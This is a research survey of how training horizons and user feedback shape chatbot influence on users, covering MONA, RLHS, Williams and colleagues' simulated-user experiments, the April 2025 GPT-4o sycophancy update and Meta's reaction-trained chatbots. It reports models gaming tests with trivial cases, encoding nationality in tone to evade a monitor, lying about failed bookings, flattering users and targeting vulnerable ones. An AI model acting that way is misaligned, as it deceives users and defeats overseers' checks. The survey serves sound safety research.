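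A planned follow-up compares prompts where a single letter is a full answer with prompts that call for repeating the whole option. A model that looks ahead should avoid the abusive option more strongly when it would have to repeat it. But a plain predictor might also pass this test. If a prompt describes an assistant that is never offensive, the letter that leads to an insult is a less likely continuation.

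*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs* proposes a test of whether a language model considers consequences beyond the current step. It uses the game from Krueger and colleagues' experiments, in which cooperating leaves a player worse off now but improves its position on the next move. One version explains the game to the model in a prompt, though the result might depend heavily on the wording. The other fine-tunes the model on the game with a myopic objective. If the model still cooperated after fine-tuning, that would be fairly strong evidence that it is dangerous, according to the proposal.

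Cooperation would be hard to interpret, however. Language models imitate people, and people often give something up for a later benefit, so a model might cooperate because it is playing a far-sighted character. Putting the game in an invented language might make it different enough from the training data to rule this out. A capable model might also recognise the published game and hide its aims. Krueger and colleagues also found that even simple Q-learners with $\gamma = 0$ sometimes cooperated, so cooperation need not mean that a model is far-sighted.

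A test for chatbots could use two copies of a conversation that differ only in whether the user will return next week to give another rating. A model that optimizes for later ratings might give the returning user a reply that earns a lower rating now but makes a higher one likely next week. But a good tutor also treats a returning student differently from someone with a single question, so the test would need cases where the reply that earns the higher rating next week is worse for the user.

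## Whether a longer horizon means more influence or less

Developers can't directly choose how a model thinks, but they can choose how far ahead its objective looks. Defenders of myopic training expect a longer horizon to produce more influence on users. But some influence pays off at once and does its damage later, and a longer horizon could discourage it. Carroll and colleagues found both opinions in earlier research and think each is right about some cases, because lengthening the horizon has three effects:

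- More kinds of influence become possible. If it takes ten steps to change someone's mind, a system trained with a horizon of five can't complete the change within the period that counts.
- Influence has more time to repay its cost. Changing someone often means giving up reward for a while, and this is only worthwhile if enough steps remain afterwards.
- Delayed costs start to count. A trick may please a user now and lower their ratings later, but the objective registers the loss only if its horizon reaches that far.

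The extra reach and time of a longer horizon favour influence, while the delayed drawbacks count against it. Any combination of these effects can apply to a given tactic, so the length of the horizon alone doesn't determine whether the tactic increases total reward.

### A tactic that pays only at middling horizons

An example in the paper's appendix combines all three effects. A system chooses at the start between doing nothing throughout and trying to influence a person throughout. The objective is real-time reward, so the person scores each step from their state at the time. Doing nothing earns 1 per step, or $H$ over a horizon of $H$. Influence takes two steps to work, and the person, still in their natural state, scores each of those steps at −10. Once changed, they score the next step at 9, the one after at 8, and so on down. For horizons of 2 or more, the total is

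$$-20 + \sum_{t=2}^{H-1} (11 - t) \;=\; -\tfrac{1}{2}H^2 + \tfrac{23}{2}H - 41$$

| Horizon | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

At a horizon of 1, the system can't change the person. From 2 to 5 it can, but doing nothing still earns more reward. Influence is the best choice from 6 to 15. At 16 it no longer is, because the person has grown so dissatisfied that losses in the later steps cancel the earlier gains. Someone who tested only horizons of 5 and 6 would conclude that longer horizons are dangerous, but testing only 15 and 16 would lead to the opposite conclusion.

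The upper limit depends on the system having to decide at the start whether to influence the person. Suppose it could wait, and the person's scores began to decline only once the influence had worked. With a horizon of 16, it could do nothing for six steps and influence the person for the last ten, earning 6 + 24 = 30 instead of 16. The same plan works at every longer horizon, because most of the person's dissatisfaction comes after the end and isn't counted. Training on conversations of a fixed length therefore gives weaker protection against influence that causes dissatisfaction later than the table suggests. But if the interaction has no fixed end and the system replans at each step, looking 16 steps ahead, its best plan always begins with waiting, so it never influences the person.

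Carroll and colleagues also construct a contrived case in which influence is optimal at odd horizons and suboptimal at even ones. They don't expect real systems to behave like this, but the case rules out any general law that influence increases or decreases with the horizon.

### When influence must win eventually

For one class of problems, Carroll and colleagues prove that a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive. Their Theorem 1 assumes that:

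- the person has only two possible cognitive states and starts in the natural one;
- a particular action, available in some situation the system can reach, moves them to the other state, and they can never return;
- the number of situations is finite, and chance plays no part in what happens;
- the objective is again real-time reward.

Under these assumptions, every optimal policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough, provided the change raises the long-run average reward per step by a fixed margin. The margin is the difference between the average some policy can earn after the change and the highest average any policy can earn without ever changing the person.

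The proof rests on the fact that a one-off cost disappears from a long-run average. Suppose it takes $k$ steps to change the person, the system loses $C$ points in total on the way, and each later step then brings an average gain of $g$. Over $H$ steps, influence comes out ahead by roughly $g(H-k) - C$, which is positive when

$$H > k + \frac{C}{g}$$

Some horizon exceeds this, however large $C$ is. Because the theorem assumes finitely many situations and no chance, any fixed policy eventually repeats a cycle, so its long-run average exists. The same assumption leaves only finitely many policies to compare, so a single long enough horizon works for every comparison. The same arithmetic gives the threshold in the conspiracy example, even though the theorem doesn't cover that example because Bob can recover.

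The theorem's "sufficiently long" horizon may be very long. If winning someone's trust first lowers a system's total ratings by 50 points and then raises them by 0.01 per reply, the system sees a net gain only after about 5,000 replies. A system trained on twenty-turn conversations would have no incentive to win trust this way. The theorem also covers both good and bad influence. For example, a reading tutor satisfies its condition if a pupil comes to enjoy harder books and then rates the lessons more highly.

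A changed person can give higher scores without even approving of the change. In another of the paper's examples, the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in their natural state, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in the changed state. In both states, they would rather the system did nothing. A system with a horizon of 1 does nothing. With a horizon of 2, it gets a total of 10 by doing nothing twice, but 25 by influencing the person once and then stopping. The influence makes the person score everything higher. With a chatbot, this could simply mean that the user has become fond of it.

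### Clickbait and habits

Carroll and colleagues' main example of influence that a longer horizon discourages is clickbait, which gets a better immediate response than ordinary news but leaves users disillusioned. Suppose, for illustration, that a trusting user scores news at 5 and clickbait at 8, a disillusioned user scores them at 1 and 0, and a step of ordinary news restores trust. A system with a horizon of 1 shows clickbait to the trusting user, because 8 is more than 5. It then shows news, which the disillusioned user scores at 1. Repeating this cycle averages 4.5 per step, less than the 5 from news alone. With a horizon of 2, clickbait followed by news totals 9 and news twice totals 10, so a system that replans at every step stays with news.

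Carroll and colleagues, citing a 2019 account by Chen, report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that the test succeeded. They warn that the same change might let a recommender learn to make its users addicted.

The example above can be extended to include such a strategy. Suppose that nagging users to come back scores 3 instead of 5 for four steps, after which they have formed a habit and every step scores 7. The system first falls 8 points behind steady news and then recovers 2 points per step, so nagging can't beat steady news at horizons of 8 or less. A replanning system with a horizon between 2 and 8 uses neither clickbait nor nagging, but one with a much longer horizon tries to form the habit. A developer who lengthened the horizon to get rid of clickbait could pass through this safe range without noticing. When Carroll and colleagues wrote, it was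 still an open question whether real recommenders had learned such strategies.

For chatbots, the effect of a longer horizon depends on how influencing users changes their later ratings. If flattered users eventually notice that the praise was empty and give lower ratings, flattery resembles clickbait, and a longer horizon reduces it. If they grow attached to the chatbot and give higher ratings, flattery satisfies the condition of Theorem 1, and a longer horizon adds to the incentive to flatter. Both probably happen, depending on the user and the kind of praise.

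### Keeping the horizon at one step

Developers could keep the horizon short and provide foresight in some other way. *MONA*, the Google DeepMind method that combines one-step training with far-sighted approval, chooses each action by

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi} \big( r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i)) \big)$$

Here $r^I$ is the reward for the immediate result, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. The system can still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action, but it has no instrumental control incentive over any later state or reward.

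The experiments come close to a direct test of the horizon, because ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA received the same rewards and differed only in horizon. In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the code earned reward for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. The pattern held across ten training runs per method.

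In another experiment, the same model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its own rewritten text. The researchers made up the data so that cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's finances doubtfully. The monitor's average penalties were below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the model's performance collapsed, which confirmed that its decisions depended on them. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as is possible without knowing nationality.

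These episodes had only two steps, so the designers also used a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, but an agent that uses one block to obstruct the camera can score twice. The agent learned to do this when trained with longer horizons, but never with a horizon of 1. When the designers added noise to the approval signal, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, though in some settings it still performed well without cheating. A short horizon therefore works best when the overseer has good foresight.

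In an interview with Filan, David Lindner, one of the designers, explained why the programming result wasn't guaranteed. One-step training gives no credit for the easy second step, but it doesn't penalise trivial tests either. If the judge had scored only correctness, trivial tests would have scored as high as thorough ones. Lindner thinks the judge scored thorough tests slightly higher even though its instructions didn't mention them, and that this was enough to produce the result. He expects human overseers to have similar preferences, because preparations for cheating usually look odd. Filan pointed out that this would fail if an overseer could tell that a plan would succeed but not that it would succeed by bad means. Lindner accepted this but thought such overseers would be rare.

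MONA's drawback is that the system can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. The designers' example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which expert commentators at first took for a mistake. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought a top player might have given the move a fair score after studying it. He proposed training a Go system on the judgement of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass its teacher. Because of this drawback, the designers don't recommend MONA for current systems, where developers can still mostly detect and correct cheating.

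MONA also does nothing about influence within one reply. The MONA paper lists sycophancy as a problem that the method can't solve. It recommends making steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, but in a conversation the natural step is a whole reply, which is long enough to contain flattery.

### Letting raters see the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, attribute this failure to raters having to guess how things will turn out. A shopper will rate a chatbot well just after it says a television has the right features, because that claim has raised the shopper's expectations. The paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

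They express the difference as two averages. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ how well things then go for the user on average:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s,z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s,z)]$$

In the foresight version, the user's beliefs $b$ determine which states of the world seem likely, and the chatbot can distort those beliefs. In the hindsight version, $P$ comes from a separate model of the world that doesn't take the chatbot's messages as input. The chatbot can still affect the user's decisions through $z$, but it can't improve its score by making the outcome look better than it is.

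In the main experiments, a chatbot acted as a shop assistant. It could see the features of three products, while a simulated customer had to ask about them and then buy one or none. The customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that failed their requirement, and between 0 and 1 for buying a suitable product, with 1 for the cheapest suitable option. Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and provided the feedback. Smaller Llama models learned from 10,000 comparisons.

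When the customer gave feedback right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One model claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the customer gave feedback only after finding out whether the product met the requirement, both satisfaction and utility rose, and the trained model said that no television met it.

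Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios:

| | Immediate verdicts (RLHF) | Hindsight verdicts (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People could hardly tell the chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward deception and that showing raters the outcome can prevent it, at least when the deception is about a fact that soon becomes known. But people only tested the finished models, and a language model made all the judgments used in training. The customers also had no way to check the products except through the chatbot.

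RLHS still gives each interaction one score, so it doesn't lengthen the horizon in the usual sense. But that score includes later results, as a long-term engagement metric does, so delayed harms count. RLHS protects users only from harms that the simulation reveals. If the simulation shows whether a television has 8K resolution but not whether it breaks within a year, the chatbot gains nothing by lying about resolution but can still gain by recommending fragile televisions.

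The method also assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed. That is reasonable for a shopper who needs a particular feature. But if the chatbot changes what people want, hindsight can bring back the problem with final reward.

*MONA* raises a different objection, that feedback based on outcomes can reward plans that take several steps. The paper tested a related method on the loan task. Instead of estimating how useful a rewritten application was, it had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as approval. The model soon learned to vary its tone with the applicant's nationality, so that nationality indirectly affected the frozen copy's decisions. Similarly, a chatbot trained by RLHS could earn reward by steering the simulated customer towards choices that score well for the wrong reasons.

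RLHS corrects raters who were misled by a single conversation, while MONA removes the reward for setting up later successes. Most complaints about chatbots today concern flattery and false claims, so the RLHS evidence is more relevant to them. Lindner told Filan that he worries much more about multi-step plans, if developers train future systems with long horizons.

### Long-term well-being as the objective

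Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a more ambitious case for looking ahead, arguing that companies should offer at least one optional mode that optimises a chatbot for users' long-term well-being. They say that raters favour comfort and agreement because they compare single replies. They give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's mixed romantic signals. Replying once that the other person is probably just busy is harmless, but doing so for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, and raters who judge each reply separately will not penalise it.

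They suggest three kinds of training signal, in order of cost:

- Raters could score each reply for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or keeping sympathy separate from agreement.
- A network could predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out, and those predictions could reward individual replies.
- Developers could follow users up and prefer whole conversations that left them with less regret or greater clarity.

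Theorem 1 shows what could go wrong with the last two. Suppose the reward is a user's weekly report of their satisfaction with life, which starts at 6 out of 10. A chatbot could help them through a difficult change of job, which loses 12 points in total over some bad weeks but then gains 2 extra points a week. Or it could persuade them to expect less from life, which loses 1 point and gains 1 extra point a week. Over $H$ weeks, helping with the job change gains $2H - 12$ points in total and lowering expectations gains $H - 1$. Lowering expectations is therefore the better strategy if $H$ is less than 11, while helping with the job change is better over longer horizons.

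This supports Anderson and colleagues' case for long follow-ups, since a survey after one month would have rewarded resignation. But the result holds only if the real improvement eventually scores higher. If the chatbot could talk someone into reporting a 9 while nothing in their life improved, a longer horizon would strengthen the incentive to do that. Measuring regret has the same weakness, because a chatbot can reduce regret by helping people decide well or by convincing them afterwards that they did.

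Anderson and colleagues recommend potential-based shaping to turn rare long-term outcomes into frequent rewards. This method adds intermediate rewards without changing which policy is optimal, so if manipulation is optimal under the long-term measure, it remains optimal after shaping. They acknowledge that shaping only helps assign credit and that developers still have to specify the right objective.

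They list manipulation among the failures that training should explicitly limit but don't say how to measure it. A ban on all influence would be useless for a mode meant to help people change. Carroll and colleagues found that under such a ban, inaction was the only optimal policy in most of their examples. They also considered allowing influence only if it beats inaction by the standards of every version of the person. This rule keeps Bob safe and in principle allows helpful influence, but when the versions disagree strongly, it may also permit only inaction.

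Outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion are harder to corrupt. A chatbot can't raise an exam result or lower a debt by making the user fond of it. But it can still influence the user to achieve these things, perhaps by unpleasant means. That is a reason to keep the paper's other safeguards: users choose whether they want an assistant, a collaborator or a coach, the chatbot explains why it disagrees, and users can overrule it.

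The paper's diagnosis suggests that the length of the horizon isn't the main problem; what the reward measures matters at least as much. Besides short-term ratings, the paper blames companies' retention goals, which reward a chatbot for bringing people back over weeks or months. Retention is already a long-term measure, but a poor one for well-being, since a person who has solved their problem may not need to return.

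### The experiment that would settle it

None of this work shows how influence on users changes with the horizon. *MONA* varied the horizon while keeping the rewards the same, but its tasks involved code, loans and blocks. Liang and colleagues measured effects on people, but they varied what the raters knew, not the horizon.

Researchers could directly test how the horizon affects influence by training several copies of one chatbot on conversations with the same group of real or simulated users, who rate each reply as they receive it. The copies would differ only in how many later ratings count towards each reply, for example none, one, five or twenty. The number of ratings, the KL penalty and the length of the conversations would all stay the same. New users would then talk to the trained copies, and researchers would compare changes in their beliefs, preferences and attachment with changes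 in people who had talked to the original chatbot or to no chatbot.

Experiments would need to measure immediate flattery separately from slower strategies, such as building trust before giving bad advice. If a longer horizon reduced flattery and increased the slower strategies, a single overall measure of influence might show no change. The conversations would also need to be long enough for slow strategies to make up for the reward they lose early on, because otherwise Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect them.

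Longer horizons also make learning harder. Each reply gets credit for more events it didn't cause, so the training signal becomes noisier. A long-horizon chatbot might therefore influence people less only because it had learned less overall. To test this, researchers could include a harmless strategy with the same delay, such as asking an early question that makes a later answer more useful. If the chatbot learned that strategy but not the manipulative one, poor learning would be an unlikely explanation for the lack of manipulation.

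## What models trained on human feedback have learned to do

An objective's incentives don't fully determine what a model learns, so the dispute also depends on how trained models behave. To tell which view a result supports, we need to know who gave the feedback and whether training could credit a reply for ratings given in later turns.

### Sycophancy and misled raters

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's answer changes with what the user seems to think. In one test, the user asks a quiz question and says which answer they think is right, sometimes naming a wrong one. In another, the user asks for comments on a poem, an argument or a maths solution and says they like it, dislike it or wrote it. A model is sycophantic if, for example, it praises a poem more because the user wrote it.

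Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reuse both tests in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They read the 2023 results, together with Ethan Perez and colleagues' 2022 questionnaires, as showing that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs, and as some evidence that RLHF contributes. They add that it is unsettled how much of this tendency comes from reinforcement learning and how much from pretraining. The tests examine single replies, so they measure the behavior that critics expect one-step training to reward, but testing a finished model can't show which stage of training produced that behavior.

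*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) bears more directly on training. As Williams and colleagues describe it, models trained with RLHF learned to convince human annotators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. A convincing wrong answer wins approval as soon as the annotator has read it, so the result fits the view that a single reply is enough to create an incentive to influence people. It also fits Lang and colleagues' analysis of evaluators who can't see everything. Williams and colleagues expect the result to understate the problem for chatbots that learn from their own users, since a model can adapt to a user but not to an unknown annotator.

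### One-turn training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users in four settings where a chatbot could raise its ratings by treating the user badly.

| Setting | Turns | What the simulated user rates highly | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or theft | To encourage the wish |
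| Political questions | 1 | Agreement with their opinions | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |
| Booking | 2 | A reply that doesn't mention that the booking failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | 2 | The conversation after they have taken a harmful step | To leave out the dangers and nudge them towards it |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. The same model usually also simulated the user and rated each of the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10. In the advice setting, GPT-4o-mini simulated the user because Llama wasn't realistic enough.

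The researchers trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses separate good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs of replies to the same prompt. This suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because a user normally rates the one reply they received. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current chatbot and trained it on the best-rated sixteenth as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. The new version then talked to new users.

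Whether the training objective in this experiment was myopic depended on the setting. Each conversation got a single score that combined the ratings of its turns, and every reply in a selected conversation received the same label. In the two-turn settings, the first reply's label therefore depended partly on the rating of the second. The therapy and political conversations ended after one reply, so the objective in those settings had a horizon of 1.

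Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four settings, including those two, and became more extreme as training went on. If the myopic argument held for all influence, there should have been little trouble in those two. In one therapy transcript, a pharmacist who gambles asks for reassurance about taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot calls her plan clever and advises her on avoiding detection. Harmful behavior also emerged in three sizes of Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

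In these runs, every simulated user gave what Williams and colleagues call gameable feedback, meaning a chatbot could win their approval by harmful means. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer sound advice. The researchers therefore mixed gameable users with others who rated sound advice higher, and gave the chatbot a short profile of each user. The profiles of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while advising nearly everyone else properly.

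Some invented ratings show why such a small minority is enough. Suppose gameable users give encouragement a 9 and sound advice a 4, while the other users give them 2 and 8. These are the average ratings if 2% of users are gameable:

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Advises everyone soundly | 7.92 |
| Encourages only the gameable users | 8.02 |

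Targeting the few users who reward bad advice earns the highest average rating, though the gain is only 0.1. The policy can learn a different reply for each kind of conversation, so it can give those users bad advice even though most users want sound advice. A company that watched only its average rating would have trouble noticing the change.

The therapy result is the clearest evidence in this debate that one-step training can produce harmful behavior towards users, but it mainly demonstrates sycophancy. The simulated users arrived wanting to drink or steal, and the chatbot approved. Williams and colleagues prefer the term "feedback gaming" to "feedback tampering" because the chatbot exploits a flaw in how users judge it and doesn't need to change their judgement. Nothing in the therapy setting rewarded the chatbot for making users easier to please later, so the result doesn't refute the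 narrower claim of the myopic view.

The same setting provides some evidence about whether one-step training makes a model think only one step ahead. Williams and colleagues asked a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasons before replying, and their prompt included repeated requests to explain why it had each goal. In one case, it wrote that it needed to validate a man's beliefs about methamphetamine "to keep him coming back to therapy", although no reward in training depended on his return. But a chatbot could easily write this by imitating how people talk about therapy, and most of the written reasons appealed to the user's own good. The researchers also warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

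### What a second turn adds

The advice setting contains a small version of the term that one-turn RLHF leaves out. The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as gambling. After the chatbot replies, the simulation randomly determines whether the user goes ahead, with a higher probability the more the reply encouraged it. Users who go ahead have a good time, which can raise their ratings in the rest of the conversation.

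Suppose a user rates a chatbot's frank warning about an activity 7, stays away from the activity, and rates the next reply 6. If the chatbot nudges the user to try it instead, the user rates the nudge 6, enjoys the activity, and rates the next reply 9. Training on each reply's own rating favors the warning by 7 to 6, but giving both replies the conversation's average rating favors the nudge by 7.5 to 6.5. The chatbot in the experiment did learn to nudge, which supports the view that a multi-turn objective can reward influencing users to get higher ratings later. But the main experiments didn't train a chatbot on the same conversations with each reply scored separately, so they can't show that the shared credit was necessary.

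The booking setting is less informative on this point. The booking has already failed by the time the chatbot writes its first reply, and the user can't see the error message, so a lie can get a good rating immediately. Shared credit may have reinforced the lying, but one-step training would also have rewarded it.

A second turn also lets the chatbot find out whom it is dealing with. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the researchers changed the clues to each user's type:

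- When the profile was gone and the opening message gave little away, the chatbot struggled to tell the two kinds apart in one turn but had no trouble in two.
- When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, only the conversation itself could reveal the difference. The chatbot then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.
- When the only clue was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, the chatbot learned the harmful behavior faster than it had when the profiles described users as gullible.

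The last result suggests that a model can target vulnerable users without understanding vulnerability, by using any detail that predicts a generous rating. The second result shows that a longer conversation can make targeting possible when a single message wouldn't. But these experiments changed two things at once, because adding a turn gave the chatbot more information about the user and also let credit pass from one reply to another.

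Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behavior compared with one or two steps. This is the paper's closest test of the horizon's effect, and taken alone it counts against the idea that longer horizons are worse. But training at those lengths was unstable, and they attribute the result to a weak training method. They still expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. The null result shows that strategies spanning many steps were hard to learn with this method, but it is little evidence about whether the objective rewarded them.

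All of these results depend on language models playing the users, including the gullible ones, and the researchers chose the weaknesses in the simulated feedback. Some of the circumstances are also artificial, since the booking tool always fails and harmful actions lead to good experiences. Williams and colleagues claim only that such behavior can emerge in plausible situations, and they don't claim to know how often it does. They considered an experiment with real users too expensive and, for these subjects, possibly unethical.

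### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried to keep the chatbot safe while it learned from users by adding safety data to each round of training. They took two public sets of safety comparisons and converted them into good and bad examples. In the therapy setting, this barely reduced the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. The safety examples could teach the chatbot to behave well in general while users' ratings still taught it to treat a recognisable minority differently.

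Filtering the conversations before training worked better. GPT-4o-mini read each one and removed those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a longer list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced harmful behavior, but none worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

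In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But training still rewarded approval, and the chatbot learned instead to raise doubts about the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather at the destination, so that the user would give up on booking. The filter often missed this tactic, even though it had access to the failed booking and instructions to treat hiding an error as deception.

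Standard tests caught little of this behavior. The researchers gave the trained chatbots the quiz and feedback tests from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy* and a well-known test for toxic language. Even chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and those trained with 2% gameable users in the therapy setting showed no difference. Adding safety data improved some scores without removing the harmful behavior, so a developer who relied on those scores might have concluded that the safety data had solved the problem.

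A language model acting as a judge could detect the blatant cases when given conversations like those used in training, but it often missed the subtler nudging in the booking and advice settings. An outside tester without such conversations may never produce the clue that triggers the behavior.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), involves two separate uses of human feedback.

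The first was in training. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's description of its reinforcement learning does not mention crediting a response with ratings from later turns. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

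The second use was in choosing what to release. OpenAI tests changes to training separately, combines those that look promising, and tries the combined model on a small number of users. It compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off, and OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response and later called that decision wrong.

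Only the reward signal works one step at a time, so only it supports the view that one reply is enough. User testing can capture longer-term effects. But the testing that informed the final decision took place after the combined model had been trained, so it can't have taught the model to flatter, though it did fail to stop the release of a sycophantic model. Tests of the separate changes may have contributed more, since each change had looked beneficial before OpenAI combined them.

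OpenAI calls this explanation an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the post gives no results for the same update without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much that signal contributed. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The account also gives RLHF some support, because if the main reward had been restraining sycophancy, one-step training doesn't always increase it, and the choice and weighting of reward signals matter a great deal.

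In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Whether this or any other longer horizon reduces flattery depends on whether users come to resent being flattered or grow fond of the chatbot.

### Training on users' reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* isolates the effect of a user signal more cleanly, because Meta's researchers varied only the weight on predicted Love reactions. Reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

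Both versions trained for Love reactions also began ending conversations. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of the original model's replies, 2.0% of the moderately weighted version's and 2.8% of the heavily weighted version's. Both trained versions asked about half as many closing questions as the original, such as whether the user needed anything else. The heavily weighted version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't asked to leave.

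The chatbot's habit of saying goodbye is what we would expect from a myopic objective. About 0.1% of messages received a Love reaction, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. Suppose saying goodbye raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% but ends the conversation. An objective that counts only the current turn favors the goodbye. If the user would otherwise have stayed for two more replies, an objective that also counted later turns would favor continuing, because three ordinary replies would earn an expected 0.003 Love reactions, compared with 0.002 for the goodbye. A chatbot that had learned to influence users to get more reactions later would have little reason to send them away. Meta's researchers note that the habit may please users in the short term at the expense of longer engagement.

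The reward can still do harm. Predicted helpfulness fell by about 4% with the moderate weight and 16% with the heavy one. The Love score also tended to penalise justified refusals, so the researchers kept a separate safety reward in the mixture. Choosing the moderate weight was a partial remedy, since that version didn't show the repeated goodbyes. The researchers measured reactions and tone, but not whether users became more dependent or came to believe false things.

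Longer-term aims can also enter a one-step reward through the choice of signal. The researchers chose Love reactions partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. But training on these reactions taught the chatbot to end conversations. A signal that predicts retention in ordinary use may stop predicting it once a model optimises for it.

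*CharacterFlywheel* describes Meta's social chatbots, for which Meta separated training from selection much as OpenAI did. The reinforcement learning is explicitly single-turn and optimizes mainly for the preferences of trained annotators. The developers considered users' behavior too noisy to be the main reward. They predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to select replies for the model to imitate. The prediction about continuing extends slightly beyond the reply, because it depends on what the user does next.

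Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved engagement in week-long tests on real users. One raised the depth of engagement, a measure of how much active users engaged, by 18.2%. The next version lowered it by 2.9%, even though the reward model for user conversations preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range of 50% to 65%. Its use of emojis also rose sharply. Optimising the one-reply score harder had produced a model that people used less, and the developers afterwards tried to keep the reward model's preference below 65%.

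The project also shows that the prompts in single-turn training needn't be independent of the model. Training on conversations with the latest version of the model, rather than older versions, increased depth of engagement by 10.6%. The developers therefore had good reason to keep refreshing the prompts, which breaks one of the conditions of the myopic argument. Still, training gave no reply credit for shaping those later prompts. The developers tracked refusals, tone, formatting and instruction-following in the responses across versions, so we can't tell from the engagement figures whether users were influenced or simply enjoyed a better chatbot.

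### How users rate conversations that could harm them

Training on user ratings is more dangerous if people approve of conversations that are bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They define a conversation as having disempowerment potential if it could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. An automated system classified 1.5 million conversations without showing the researchers the raw text.

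The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. These conversations mostly involved sycophantic validation, such as confirming a user's belief that others were persecuting them, and seldom involved made-up claims. In most conversations where the risk was moderate or severe, the potential for distortion grew as the conversation went on.

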